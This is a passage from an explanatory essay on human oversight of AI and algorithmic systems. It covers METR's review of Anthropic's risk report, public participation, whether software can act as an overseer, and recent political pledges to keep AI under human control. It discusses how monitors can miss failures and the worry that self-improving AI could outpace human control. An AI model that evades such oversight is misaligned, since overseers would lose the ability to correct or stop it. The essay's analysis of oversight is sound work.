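METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers would not have known how much was missing. METR could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

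METR could observe a great deal, but only with the company's agreement, and it could do little except publish. A public supervisor with a legal right of access would not need that agreement, and could act on confidential evidence without publishing it. The AI Act gives national authorities part of this power by letting them demand a high-risk system's training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. The public would still have to trust the supervisor's account of the evidence, so the supervisor would need some oversight too.

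### Society in the loop

Even experts with full access can't determine how many honest people an agency may wrongly flag to catch one more fraud. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan argued in 2018 that such questions call for "society in the loop", which he described as a human in the loop plus a social contract. An ordinary human in the loop is one person who corrects a system with a narrow purpose. When a system affects many people with conflicting interests, society first has to agree on how to trade off its values, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. People then need ways to check that the system follows the agreement.

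For the fraud score, the public could debate how readily the computer should flag a claim, parliament could then set a limit, and auditors could check each year whether the agency had stayed within it. People could take part in the debate without understanding the software, but they would need honest figures.

The opinions of a whole society are difficult to turn into a rule. Rahwan and colleagues built a website, the Moral Machine, which collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The answers came from volunteers and differed between countries. A majority may also be willing to let an unpopular minority bear the burdens, so fundamental rights must still limit what the public can approve.

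Participation can miss the people who matter most. Suppose 5% of adults claim benefits and the agency picks 12 adults at random for a citizens' panel. There is a 54% chance that the panel will include no claimants. Open consultations have a similar problem, because people who are afraid of the agency are unlikely to attend its meetings. The agency could reserve places for claimants and ask an independent charity to run the sessions.

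Green would ideally involve the public while an agency is still deciding which problems an algorithm should address. Claimants could then argue for a simpler form instead of a fraud score. Once the agency has paid for the software, they will probably discuss only how to adjust it.

### Must an overseer be human?

If people are often poor at spotting errors, software might do the job better. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks why laws require human overseers. A person who is ill, badly trained or under pressure from an unscrupulous manager may be less predictable than a program with fixed limits. Salgado-Criado would first establish what oversight has to achieve, then choose a person, an institution, an algorithm or a combination according to speed, reliability, cost and precision. In banks, for example, software could handle low-priority money-laundering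 alerts so that staff have time for serious ones.

A program could help oversee the fraud score. It could compare the number of claims in every district each night and alert someone to an unusual fall, which would be tedious work for an analyst. But somebody would first have to think of measuring claims by district. A program trained on the agency's records could also have the same blind spots as the score and miss the same frauds.

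Salgado-Criado uses the example of a lift that injures its passengers to answer the usual reply that oversight needs someone who can be held to account. Nobody was operating the lift, but the manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may be responsible. By the same reasoning, someone can be responsible for an AI system's decisions even if no person made or checked each one.

The lift example does show that the person responsible for a machine need not be the one who watches it. However, only a person or a company can be responsible for the lift, not its safety sensor. If a monitoring program fails to detect that claims have collapsed, someone must answer for choosing and relying on that program.

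Salgado-Criado compares the dispute to one in democratic theory between "output legitimacy", which depends on good results, and "input legitimacy", which depends on having the right people decide. Software may one day get better results than human overseers. Even then, citizens could reasonably insist that officials they can remove decide what the software looks for and when to suspend the score. For a large infrastructure, it is probably best to have programs do most of the monitoring and give named people the authority to act on what the programs find.

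### What political leaders mean by human control

National leaders have recently begun to demand human control over AI as a whole. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. In the parliamentary hearing that day, the MP Liam Byrne said companies were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop" (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

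Burnham proposed four guardrails, which use several senses of control and oversight. The first is that AI should do what "we" want, with people able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. This describes a human on the loop, and it sensibly includes observing as well as intervening. Two others concern oversight of developers, who must be open about risks and let independent experts check how they manage them. The last is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. Burnham also wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, which would put those governments in command.

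The statement doesn't define who "we" are. If a company's executives can halt a self-improving system but the public and its government can't, humans still have control in one sense, but most people don't. The statement also leaves open how quickly someone must be able to step in, and what counts as going wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, which may settle some of these questions. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

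China's wording is shorter. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the official Chinese account said the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes this to Xi alone rather than presenting it as an agreement. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

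The Chinese phrase seems closest to control as the ability to limit or stop AI, but it doesn't specify who has that ability or what they must be able to do. Thorbecke argues that Chinese officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if this threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. If that is right, "human control" could largely mean control by the state, which is much narrower than Burnham's appeal to elected governments.

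The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement about weapons, but accounts of it differ in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This covers every such decision, but a person who approves whatever the computer recommends is arguably "involved". Thorbecke quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That sounds more like a human in the loop, but it leaves out minor actions, and nobody has defined "major". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

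The managers of the invented fraud score can switch it off at any time, so it would already be "under human control" in the Chinese wording. But it would fail the first British guardrail, because the managers can't tell that it is frightening honest people away.
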